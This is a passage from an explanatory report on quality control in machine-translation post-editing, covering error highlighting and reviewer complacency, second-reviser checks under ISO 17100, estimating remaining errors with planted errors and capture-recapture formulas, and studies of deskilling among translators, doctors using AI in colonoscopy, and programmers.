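In three of the four comparisons, editors with marks from software left more major errors than editors without marks. No type of mark reduced major errors in both languages. Human marks had the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch, which suggests that differences between individual editors matter at least as much as the marks. The planted errors are a clearer test because everyone agrees they are wrong, but they are cruder than most errors a translation system makes.

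### Do reviewers neglect unmarked text?

If marks make reviewers complacent, reviewers with marks should change less of the unmarked text than reviewers without them. The Dutch editors did so with every type of mark and on both kinds of text, but this difference again comes from the one heavy editor, who worked without marks. The fast and slow Dutch editors without marks changed no more of the unmarked text, or barely more, than editors of the same speed who had marks. The Italian editors changed more of the unmarked text when they had marks.

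The planted errors that xCOMET missed are better evidence of complacency than the amount of editing. xCOMET failed to mark a planted addition in either language. All six editors without marks removed it, but only three of the six with marks did, as we would expect if the marks made them complacent. But on a corrupted acronym that xCOMET also missed in both languages, the editors with marks did slightly better, with two corrections against one.

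Two errors are too few to settle the matter. Some editors also trusted the marks less when they were poor, and reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". Marks that are wrong often enough to be ignored may do little harm, but reviewers would have more reason to skip unmarked text if the marks were more accurate.

Evidence from people who rate translations is somewhat more reassuring. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave raters error marks generated by software, which they could accept, delete or add to. The raters took 31 seconds per marked error instead of 71, the quality of their ratings was the same, and automation bias was low. The software was set to mark many possible errors, so raters had less reason to look for unmarked ones. Raters don't have to write corrections, so a post-editor would probably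 save less time.

### Offering a correction with the mark

A mark shows the post-editor that a word may be wrong but not what the problem is. Software can also suggest a replacement. In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professional translators corrected short English-to-Dutch translations of news and medical texts. Each worked on two texts without marks, two with xCOMET's marks, two with marks wherever a language model had rewritten the draft, and two with the same marks plus the model's wording. Translators could see the suggested wording by pointing at a mark and insert it with a click.

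For the question "How to find out if you're flying on a Boeing?", the Dutch draft used *ontdekken* ("to discover"), and the model suggested *erachter komen*, which is more idiomatic. The draft was already understandable, so the suggestion arguably encouraged over-editing. Translators accepted about half of the suggestions on average, with individual rates from 27 to 77 percent.

Neither the marks nor the suggestions significantly affected speed or overall quality. Still, six of the eight translators believed the suggestions had made them faster, and seven believed the suggestions had improved their translations. They also preferred suggestions to marks alone, partly because a needless mark was less annoying when it came with an alternative.

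The marks did help with serious errors. Van Tellingen and colleagues planted 16 such errors, two in each text. Translators corrected 62.5 percent of them without marks, 90.6 percent with either type of mark, and 84.4 percent with suggestions. Again, most translators thought the marks alone had made no difference to the errors they found. The lower figure for suggestions may be due to chance, but a reviewer can also accept a suggestion without checking the source.

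Translators caught 90.6 percent of the planted errors when every one was marked. The software had found only 11 of the 16 errors in one case and 10 in the other, and van Tellingen and colleagues marked the rest by hand. If those five or six errors had stayed unmarked and translators had caught them at their usual rate of 62.5 percent, the overall catch rate would have been about 80 percent.

Suggestions may be more useful when translators can see what each one is for. A translator interviewed for *CHORUS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) complained that a chatbot rewrites everything at once, so it's unclear whether it has fixed the terminology or just changed the style. Wang and colleagues built a system with seven AI assistants, each handling one aspect of the translation, such as accuracy, terminology or style. Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators finished their work in 33.8 percent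 less time with it than with an ordinary chatbot. The experiment didn't test post-editing without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions themselves saved time.

### When marks are worth using

Neither experiment with post-editors found a general gain in speed, so saving time isn't a good reason for a company to buy marking software. The reason to use marks is to help reviewers catch serious errors, and their value depends on how many of those errors the software finds.

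If the software marks a share *s* of the serious errors, and reviewers correct a share *M* of the marked errors and *U* of the unmarked ones, their overall catch rate is *sM* + (1 − *s*)*U*. Marks help only if this exceeds the catch rate without them. In van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment, *M* was about 0.91 and the catch rate without marks was 0.625. If the software marks 11 of 16 errors, as xCOMET did in that experiment, marks raise the catch rate even if reviewers miss nearly all the unmarked errors. If it marks only 30 percent, the benefit disappears once complacency lowers *U* from 0.625 to about 0.5.

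Marks are therefore most promising for texts in which a wrong number or name could do serious harm, and in languages and subjects that the software handles well. They are less promising for subtle errors of meaning, and *QE4PE* predicts little benefit in languages with little training data. For a high-stakes text, the threshold for marking should be low, because a false alarm wastes a few seconds and a missed error may be much more serious.

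A company could also have reviewers check the draft once without marks and then turn the marks on, though nobody appears to have tested this order. The marks then couldn't affect how carefully anyone reads the first time, and the second look would take less time than rereading the whole text. Several of the Dutch translators wanted to be able to switch the marks on and off.

A company can test whether marking likely errors makes its reviewers neglect unmarked text. It plants errors in a draft, leaves some of them unmarked, and gives the draft to one group of reviewers with the marks and to a second group without any. If the first group catches fewer of the unmarked errors than the second, the marks are making reviewers less careful with unmarked text.

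## Adding a second reviewer and measuring what slips through

Highlighting suspect words prompts the same reviewer to check them again. Many translation companies also pay a second person to check the whole text, a step called revision. Revision is worth the fee if it removes enough of the errors that the first reviewer missed or introduced. To judge that, a company has to estimate how many errors remain after each check.

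### The second person in ISO 17100

ISO 17100, *Translation services* (2015), is the main international standard for human translation and distinguishes three kinds of checking. Translators check their own work, a reviser compares the translation with the source, and a reviewer reads only the translation to judge whether it suits its purpose. The reviser must have a translator's skills and qualifications, plus experience translating or revising in the subject. The reviewer must be a specialist in the subject.

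ISO 17100 requires a second person to revise every translation, according to *ISO Blog 17100 Translation Services Review* by ATC, the British association of translation companies. Mossop, Hong and Teixeira say in *Self-revision* that translators must at least reread their whole translation, but need to compare it with the source only if time permits. The second person may therefore be the first to compare the finished text with the source from beginning to end.

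ISO 17100 doesn't cover machine translation followed by post-editing, so its rule that a second person must check the translation doesn't apply there. ISO doesn't count it as post-editing when a translator uses a machine's suggestion inside translation software. The same correction to the same machine-translated sentence can therefore count as post-editing in one workflow but not in another.

ISO's *Translation services* is due for a second edition, and a working group has prepared a draft. ATC expects a debate over whether post-editing should count as revision or as an unrevised first translation. A post-editor compares a translation with its source, as a reviser does, but if that comparison counts as the revision, no second person checks for errors the post-editor introduces.

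### An experiment with two rounds of checking

Zouhar and colleagues tested both stages with professional translators working from English into Czech. They used 99 passages from eight documents, including news articles, a lease and technical documentation. Thirteen machine translation systems translated every passage. Eleven were variants of one research system, most saved at different points in its training, and the other two were Google's and Microsoft's. The researchers also included an existing human translation and a version with no translation, for a total of 15 versions of each document.

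Fifteen post-editors each worked through all eight documents, seeing each document in a different version. They knew that the translations might be human or machine-made, but not which ones were which.

| Starting point | Seconds per word |
|---|---|
| Human translation | 3.17 |
| Machine draft, fastest system | 4.10 |
| Machine draft, average of 13 systems | 5.83 |
| No draft (translation from scratch) | 6.00 |
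| Machine draft, slowest system | 8.25 |

The paper's overall average of 5.66 seconds a word includes the human translation and the work done from scratch. Post-editing the machine drafts alone averaged 5.83 seconds, a saving of only 3 percent, compared with about 40 percent at Autodesk and TranslateMedia. Post-editing took longer than translating from scratch for six of the 13 systems.

Better systems didn't reliably save time either. Zouhar and colleagues ranked the systems by BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Editing output from the lowest-scoring system, with a BLEU of 25, took 5.13 seconds a word, while editing output from one of the best, with a BLEU of 37, took 8.01. Across all the systems, each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.04 seconds more per word, but among the top eight it was associated with 0.51 seconds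 less. The researchers treat these opposite results as a sign that the relationship is uncertain.

Some of that uncertainty comes from the design. Only one person post-edited each version of each document, so a system's average depends partly on which eight people received its drafts. The timing data also included breaks, and one recorded time was 1,482 seconds per word. The researchers limited thinking time to ten seconds per word and say a different limit could have changed the results.

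Seventeen other professionals then revised the texts. They averaged 3.33 seconds a word on the post-edited machine drafts, or 57 percent of the time the post-editing had taken. The two stages together took 9.2 seconds a word for machine drafts and 9.4 for translations from scratch.

The revisers changed much less than the post-editors had. Zouhar and colleagues measured this with chrF, which compares short runs of characters and gives identical texts a score of 1. On average, the post-edited texts scored 0.75 against the machine drafts, and the revised texts scored 0.93 against the post-edited ones. The researchers conclude that post-editors had already resolved most of the errors. However, the higher score could also reflect errors the revisers missed, since those leave the text unchanged too.

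### Raw machine output among the edited texts

The researchers also gave the revisers some texts that no one had post-edited: the raw drafts from one of the best systems and the original human translation. They told the revisers that a text might be unedited machine output, but not which texts were.

Besides correcting the texts, the revisers rated each error they found from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical). The severity figures below are average total ratings per sentence.

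| Text the revisers received | Severity of errors found | Similarity after revision | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machine drafts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 3.96 |
| The same drafts after post-editing | 0.28 | 0.95 | 2.34 |
| Unedited human translation | 0.59 | 0.87 | 5.31 |

The average severity was 0.51, and the raw drafts had the worst score of any text, yet the revisers changed them little. When post-editors worked on the same drafts, their texts had a similarity of 0.80 to the originals, and they took 8.01 seconds a word, about twice as long as the revisers. The revisers changed the raw drafts less than some texts that a post-editor had already corrected.

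One explanation is that revisers expect a nearly finished text and so look for less to correct. If so, a company that sends a poor draft straight to revision can't rely on the reviser to do the extra work it needs.

But Zouhar and colleagues also told the revisers, unlike the post-editors, to correct only true errors and leave matters of preference alone, so some of the post-editors' additional changes may have been over-editing. The revisers were also different people and may have edited more lightly in general. A serious error can take very little editing to fix. The high severity score shows that the revisers noticed serious problems in the raw drafts, and they may well have corrected them.

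The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because they also applied to the human translation, which the revisers changed more even though they rated its errors as less severe. Perhaps the human translator had translated more freely, and free translations take longer to check and need more rewriting to bring them closer to the source.

The experiment can't show whether the revisers missed more errors than the post-editors did, because no one independently counted the errors left after revision. It does suggest that post-editing was useful, since the revisers found errors with a total severity of 0.83 per sentence in the raw drafts and 0.28 in the post-edited ones, a fall of two-thirds.

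### When two people check the same draft

If two people each catch 75 percent of errors independently, a draft with 12 errors should have three left after the first check and fewer than one after the second, assuming neither person adds new ones. More errors are likely to remain if those the first person misses are also hard for the second to find.

*Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra, 2019) compares machine drafts with their post-edited and revised versions from the German department of the European Commission's translation service. When a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a wrong term or a stylistic error in a sentence, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence.

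This is partly good news, because the revisers were finding problems that the post-editors had left or created. But Vardaro and colleagues think the machine's draft had primed the staff. For example, a post-editor might replace one wrong term but keep another, so the draft still influences the reviser through the corrected text. *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing* calls this "a certain transitivity" between the machine and the post-editors.

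The pattern may have other causes. Some source sentences are difficult for everyone, and two translators who disagree about a term may each change it. The Commission texts all started as machine drafts, so they can't show whether revisers would return to the same sentences in translations made from scratch. A record of corrections also leaves out the errors that both people missed.

Riley and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a second person helps. When their raters reviewed another person's error marks, they added new marks equal to 59 percent of the original number in Chinese-to-English and 55 percent in English-to-German, compared with 30 and 41 percent when they rechecked their own.

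Raters also sometimes trusted a colleague's work too much. The researchers inserted false error marks where three earlier raters had all found nothing wrong. On average, raters left 13 percent of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 25 percent in English-to-German. A few raters raised these averages, including one who kept 79 percent. The median rater kept about 9 percent in Chinese-to-English and 13.5 percent in English-to-German.

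How much a second check adds depends on how hard the remaining errors are to find. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated people checking software that contained both easy and hard errors. Suppose a translation has 20 easy errors, each of which any reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, each with a 10 percent chance. On average, the post-editor corrects 19 of the 30 errors, or 63 percent, and leaves 11.

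A reviser can expect to correct only 2.7 of the 11 remaining errors, about a quarter, because nine of them are hard to catch. That leaves 8.3 errors. If revision costs 57 percent of the £60 post-editing fee used in earlier examples, or £34, each error removed costs about £13. It would cost about £5 if the reviser matched the post-editor's catch rate and corrected seven.

A company could get more from the second reviewer's fee by choosing someone likely to miss different errors than the first reviewer. For a medical text, that might be a doctor who can read the source language.

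### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure

Companies often record how much each reviewer changes, because software can calculate it. In the earlier lease example, the draft *Der Mieter haftet für Frostschäden* makes the tenant liable for frost damage, but the source says the tenant is not liable. One reviewer corrects the error by inserting *nicht*, which is one edit in a six-word sentence, for a translation edit rate (TER) of 0.17. Another reviewer misses the error but prefers a different word order and writes *Für Frostschäden haftet der Mieter*. Ignoring capital letters, this takes two moves in a five-word sentence, for a TER of 0.40.

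The number of passages that a second checker wants to change is an unreliable measure of the errors that remain, because it depends on how strict the checker is. In *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 4,031 passages translated from English into German, and three models then checked the same corrected text for remaining errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 5.1 percent of the passages, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 21.7 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 31.8 percent. The paper suggests that the stronger models applied stricter standards to minor or stylistic points.

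A company needs to know both what share of the errors its reviewers catch and how many errors remain. With neural drafts, for example, Yamada's students caught a smaller share of the errors but left fewer in the text.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company could measure the catch rate by planting errors in a draft. This is cheaper than paying experts to mark every error beforehand, and experts miss some too. Someone changes a number, replaces a term or removes a negation, keeps a list of the changes, and later counts how many the reviewer corrected. They must then undo any changes the reviewer missed before the text is published.

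Suppose a reviewer corrects 10 of 13 planted errors, or 77 percent. With so few errors, luck has a large effect on the score. A standard way to show this is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For a reviewer who caught 10 of 13 errors, the interval runs from about 50 to 92 percent. For a colleague who caught seven, it runs from 29 to 77 percent, so the test wouldn't reliably show which of them was better. If the first reviewer caught 100 of 130, the rate would still be 77 percent, but the interval would narrow to 69 to 83 percent.

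A company should spread 130 errors over many jobs, because putting them all into one leaflet would make errors unusually common, and people tend to find a larger share of common targets than of rare ones. It can also give the same errors to several reviewers, as *QE4PE* did. But all the reviewers may miss an error that is especially hard to spot, so six people checking the same 13 errors provide less information than checks of 78 different errors would.

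The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose the reviewer who caught 10 of the 13 planted errors also corrected 18 of the machine's own errors. If the reviewer caught both kinds at the same rate, the machine made about 18/0.77, or 23, errors, and about five remain. With the catch rates at the ends of the interval, the estimate ranges from about two to 18 remaining errors.

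This estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. A company can make the test more realistic by planting mistranslations from its own past jobs, including some that earlier reviewers missed and clients later reported.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers' overlap

If two reviewers check the same draft separately, each one's findings can be used to test the other, without any planted errors. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors and reviewer B finds 18, with 15 in common. A found 15 of the 18 errors that B found, or 83 percent. If A also found 83 percent of all the errors in the draft, the draft had 20/0.83, or about 24, errors. Together the reviewers found 23 different errors, so about one remains.

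The mathematician George Pólya proposed this method for proofreaders in the 1970s, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) explains the reasoning. Suppose a text has *e* errors and the two readers independently catch shares *p* and *q* of them. The first finds about *pe* errors, the second about *qe*, and both find about *pqe*. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives an estimate of *e*. In the example, that is 20 × 18/15 = 24.

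Klazar also proved a minimum for how often the estimate will be close to the true total. With catch rates like those of A and B, a text needs about 7,900 errors before the proof guarantees an estimate within 20 percent of the true total 95 percent of the time. Estimates are usually much better than this worst-case guarantee, but the result is still a reason not to rely on small counts.

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones they catch again. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to a study of fish in 1896. They also improve the formula for cases where two people each search for everything they can find. If the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the expected number that both missed is about (*a* − *c* + 1)(*b* − *c* + 1)/*c*. For A and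 B, this is 6 × 4/15, or 1.6, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Unlike Pólya's formula, this one doesn't imply that no errors remain when both reviewers find the same ones.

A company can't apply this method to ordinary revision, because the reviser sees a text from which the post-editor has already removed errors. It has to pay two people to review the original draft separately, and it may be able to afford that only for a sample of its texts.

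The estimate is too low when both reviewers miss the same hard errors. In the earlier example, with 20 easy and 10 hard errors, two reviewers working separately would get these results on average:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by each reviewer | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.1 | 16.3 |
| Missed by both | 0.2 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

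Pólya's formula gives 19 × 19/16.3, or about 22 errors. Together the reviewers have found nearly 22, so the draft seems almost free of errors, but more than eight remain. Under the formula, such close agreement implies that the reviewers have found nearly everything, but they agree so often because they find the same easy errors. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst when some items are much harder to find than others, though they consider a minimum estimate better than none.

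Software engineers have run into this problem when estimating how many faults remain after people inspect a program or its design. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) reports that capture-recapture underestimated the number of remaining faults, and that a correction based on past experience improved the estimate. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

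El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about using two inspectors, because a company may only need to decide whether to check a document again. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 errors, but the method estimates that there were only 24. The estimated catch rate is 83 percent and the true one is 67 percent. If the company requires at least 57 percent, both figures lead to the same decision. If it required 75 percent, it would rely on the estimate and accept a document that should be checked again.

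Marking acceptable text as wrong has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that no one ever catches again. Suppose four of reviewer A's 20 errors were only matters of taste, and B had marked none of them. The correct estimate would be 16 × 18/15, or about 19 errors instead of 24.

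This could easily happen with translations, because reviewers often disagree about what counts as an error. In Riley and colleagues' study, raters deleted between a fifth and a quarter of the marks another person had made. A third person should therefore settle which marks are real errors before anyone calculates the overlap.

Planted errors can then help show whether the reviewers share a blind spot. If the overlap in their findings suggests that A and B missed only one or two errors, but they missed the same four of ten planted mistranslations, the company should assume that many more real errors remain.

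## Keeping reviewers able to do the work themselves

People who worry about machine translation's effect on translators usually worry about one of three things: practised translators losing their skill, newcomers never acquiring it, or the profession running short of people. A post-editor who keeps missing mistranslations may no longer read the source as closely as they once did, or may never have learned to read it closely.

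To show that experienced translators lose skill, researchers would have to test them without machine help before and after a long period of post-editing, and compare them with similar translators who kept translating by hand. To show that newcomers don't learn, they would have to train one group with machine drafts and another without, then test both unaided. A shortage of translators shows up in counts of who joins and leaves the profession. It depends largely on pay, and can occur without a decline in skill, just as skill can decline without a shortage.

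### What studies of translators have tested

No published study appears to have retested working post-editors on unaided translation. The argument that post-editing erodes their skill relies mainly on surveys, interviews and comparisons with other professions. Translators who say that translating from scratch has become harder may be right, but they may only be slower and no less accurate than before.

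The closest evidence on newcomers is Lesznyák's study, which tested translation students in the first and second years of their training. Ten translated from scratch both times, and 13 post-edited both times.

| Average errors per student | From scratch, first year | From scratch, second year | Post-editing, first year | Post-editing, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.65 | 8.30 | 7.19 | 6.46 |
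| Fluency | 5.55 | 5.10 | 4.31 | 2.69 |
| Style | 5.80 | 5.85 | 5.96 | 5.58 |
| Terminology | 3.40 | 3.90 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Total | 25.40 | 23.15 | 21.12 | 19.12 |

The students received ordinary translation training without specific lessons in post-editing, and the post-editing group never took the test unaided. The study therefore can't show whether learning on machine drafts makes people worse at translating on their own. Students did post-edit better after two years of this training, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of them might have improved anyway.

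Lesznyák writes that the post-editors improved more than the students who translated from scratch, but the post-editors' total errors fell slightly less, by 2.00 against 2.25, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The post-editors' improvement was statistically significant only because it varied less from student to student. About four-fifths of it came from making fewer fluency errors. Their accuracy errors fell by only 0.73, which could be due to chance.

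Terminology errors rose in both groups, and the rise was significant among the post-editors. A separate analysis of the same students found that they tended to use poor online dictionaries and sometimes looked nothing up. The groups were also small, and Lesznyák excluded four students from these comparisons because they switched methods between the two tests.

### How students and professionals differ

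If reviewers need translation skill, professionals should do better than students, especially on accuracy errors. In *A translation robot for each translator?*, Daems (2016) had both groups translate and post-edit general texts from English into Dutch. The overall quality of their work was similar, but the professionals made fewer accuracy errors. Students left out more of the source and had particular trouble with passages where the machine translation had changed the meaning.

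The European Union translators and the students in Schaeffer's study also differed in how they handled errors, but working speed may not reveal the difference. Rojo López and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and students in how long they took to post-edit an article, or in how long their eyes rested on each spot. The students were 20 or 21 and had only just learned to post-edit, while the professionals had a median of 16.5 years' experience as translators.

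Professionals have more practice than students, but people who translate badly may also have left the profession. Daems also describes the effects of experience as limited. Still, the professionals' advantage was in accuracy, which is what reviewers need most.

The professionals in Rojo López and colleagues' study had been post-editing for a median of seven years, less than half their time as translators. Most of what researchers know about professional post-editors probably comes from people like them, who learned to translate by hand first. Their performance may not predict how well someone who has only ever post-edited will review.

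### Experienced doctors after AI arrives

The best-known measurement of skill loss among experienced professionals comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

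The share of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. If AI caused the fall, reviewers who get used to seeing likely errors marked may search less well when the marks are missing. Three months seems too short to lose an ability built over decades, so a change in habit or attention is more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated.

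AI may not have been the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only this one study. It points out that seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance.

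The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than the same doctors had found without it a few months earlier. Yet randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become worse even with the software on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them were also used to AI and so did worse without it.

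*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that gave doctors AI software and then took it away. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Examinations that found a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
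|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the software was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain in detection. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the software.

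The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout. The inexperienced doctors took part for about two years, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as much as in Poland. The trial makes a large permanent loss less likely but can't rule one out.

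### Programmers learning with AI

The strongest evidence on newcomers comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two short programs with it. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

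The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percent of the available marks, although the paper gives 17 percent. They weren't significantly faster on average, though all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 programmers without AI did not. The score gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the part of the quiz most like review. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI met more errors and had to fix them on their own.

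Quiz scores differed widely depending on how people used the assistant. Twelve programmers asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and averaged 69 percent, about as well as the people without AI. Another twelve came to rely on it to write or fix their code, and averaged 33 percent. Those who only asked conceptual questions took 22 minutes, just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it the whole task. But the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

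The quiz came straight after a session of about half an hour, so the trial can't show what happens over a career. An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), had a different result. Beginners who had used a code generator did about as well once they lost access to it as those who hadn't used one, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. They had also modified code by hand during training, which may have given them the practice that the programmers who relied on AI missed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) associates weaker learning with help that replaces a person's own reasoning, based on logic puzzle tests given before and after people had access to AI.

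Evidence on longer periods is scarce. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the datasets with millions of records of AI use do not measure learning, and the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants.

### Whether a reviewer still needs the old skill

One expert who commented on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said that an unsupervised AI system could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale. The expert was responding to the view that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it, which they summed up as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

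Lesznyák's figures give translators a similar reason for doubt. First-year students who started from a machine draft made fewer accuracy errors (7.19) than second-year students who translated by hand (8.30). An employer might conclude that a good translation system is worth more than two years of training.

A company that needs reviewers would learn more from the number of errors in the draft before editing. If the draft had 7.5 accuracy errors, the first-year students removed almost none of them, and the company could have published it unedited without paying the students.

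Others argue that reviewing is a new skill that replaces the old one. Jean Nitzke and Silvia Hansen-Schirra, quoted in Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation Research 2022*, call post-editing "a complex task" that needs specific skills. Pavlović and Antunović break the task down into finding errors, telling necessary edits from unnecessary ones, and making the edits properly.

The inflation report discussed earlier illustrates these abilities. To find that *2 por ciento* is wrong for *knapp zwei Prozent*, a reviewer has to know that *knapp* means "just under" and notice that the Spanish has no equivalent. Deciding that the difference matters takes some knowledge of central banks. The correction, *algo menos del 2 por ciento*, adds only a few words.

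A reviewer who had become slow and awkward at translating from scratch could still catch the error, because catching it doesn't require composing a whole sentence or translating 2,000 words in a day. But a reviewer who had stopped reading German closely, or had never learned to, would probably miss it. A dictionary helps only when the reviewer already suspects a word. Knowing the subject can make up for some lack of translation skill, as when researchers corrected more errors in abstracts from their own field than linguists and translators did.

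Understanding the source is the part of translation skill that matters most for accuracy. Post-editing may give people less practice at it, since the Greek professionals in the eye-tracking study looked at the source much less when they post-edited. Lesznyák's language tests suggest that two years of translation training may improve students' reading but not their grammar. Nobody seems to have tested whether two years of post-editing would have the same effect.

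Working with AI doesn't automatically teach people to review it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group's biggest shortfall was in finding errors. According to surveys that Lesznyák reviews, translation agencies look for much the same skills in translators and post-editors, but this only shows what employers prefer.

### Regular work without the machine

An employer could have reviewers translate some texts by hand. At the earlier fees of £100 per thousand words for translation and £60 for post-editing, post-editing 500,000 words a year costs £30,000. Translating a tenth of those words by hand instead would add £2,000, or about 7 percent.

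No study has shown that this preserves a translator's skill, and the Polish results are discouraging. After the software arrived, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time didn't prevent it. The Norwegian doctors gave up the software completely, and their detection rates ended close to where they had started. Translating by hand for a month might therefore help more than translating one job in ten by hand, but this is a guess based on two studies of doctors.

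### Training before using the tool

New translators could learn to translate by hand before they see machine drafts. Having a trainee do their first 50,000 words this way would cost £2,000 more than post-editing at the same fees, plus the cost of correcting the extra mistakes. Among Lesznyák's beginners, those who translated from scratch averaged 11.44 accuracy errors, while those who post-edited averaged 7.87.

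Some evidence suggests that trainees should learn to translate before they learn to post-edit. Lesznyák's students became better post-editors without being taught post-editing, but the study didn't compare them with students who used machine drafts from the start. The rise in terminology errors suggests that trainees also need some teaching on what machines get wrong. Daems recommends practice in post-editing, along with lessons for students on finding and fixing accuracy errors. In Zhang and Torres-Hostench's course, students learn to spot a machine's mistakes, then to classify them, and then to correct them.

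Experienced people may also need to start by hand when they move to a new subject. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with seven or more years' experience scored lower on average if they had used AI to learn the library. A translator moving from contracts to medical reports could do the first few by hand. Letting trainees ask AI for explanations but not for finished drafts would take less time, though the evidence for this comes from programmers who chose to work that way.

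### Periodic tests

A test could have reviewers translate one passage unaided and correct another that contains planted errors. The first part would show whether they can still translate, and the second whether any loss of skill affects their reviewing. Translating a thousand words would cost £100, plus the marker's fee.

Tests like this are better at detecting changes in a group than in one person. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of *d* errors, a company needs to test about (2.8*s*/*d*)² people twice, where *s* is the standard deviation of their individual changes. Among Lesznyák's students who translated from scratch, the average change was 2.25 errors and the standard deviation was 5.45, so a company would need about 46 people to detect a change of that size. Budzyń and colleagues advised caution about results for individual doctors because each had performed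 too few examinations.

Someone also has to supervise the test. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens, and confirmed that nobody in the group without AI was using it.

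A test may show which reviewers can do the work themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for competitions and can use AI freely. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those who had qualified for the main student competitions. Among newer users who reached the university-level competition, those whose practice had shifted most towards AI tended to do better when working without AI. The paper suggests that qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to replace practice rather than add to it. The study is observational, but if that explanation is right, an unaided test could help a company choose its reviewers, even if it did nothing to maintain or restore their skill.

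## Reviewing AI-written code

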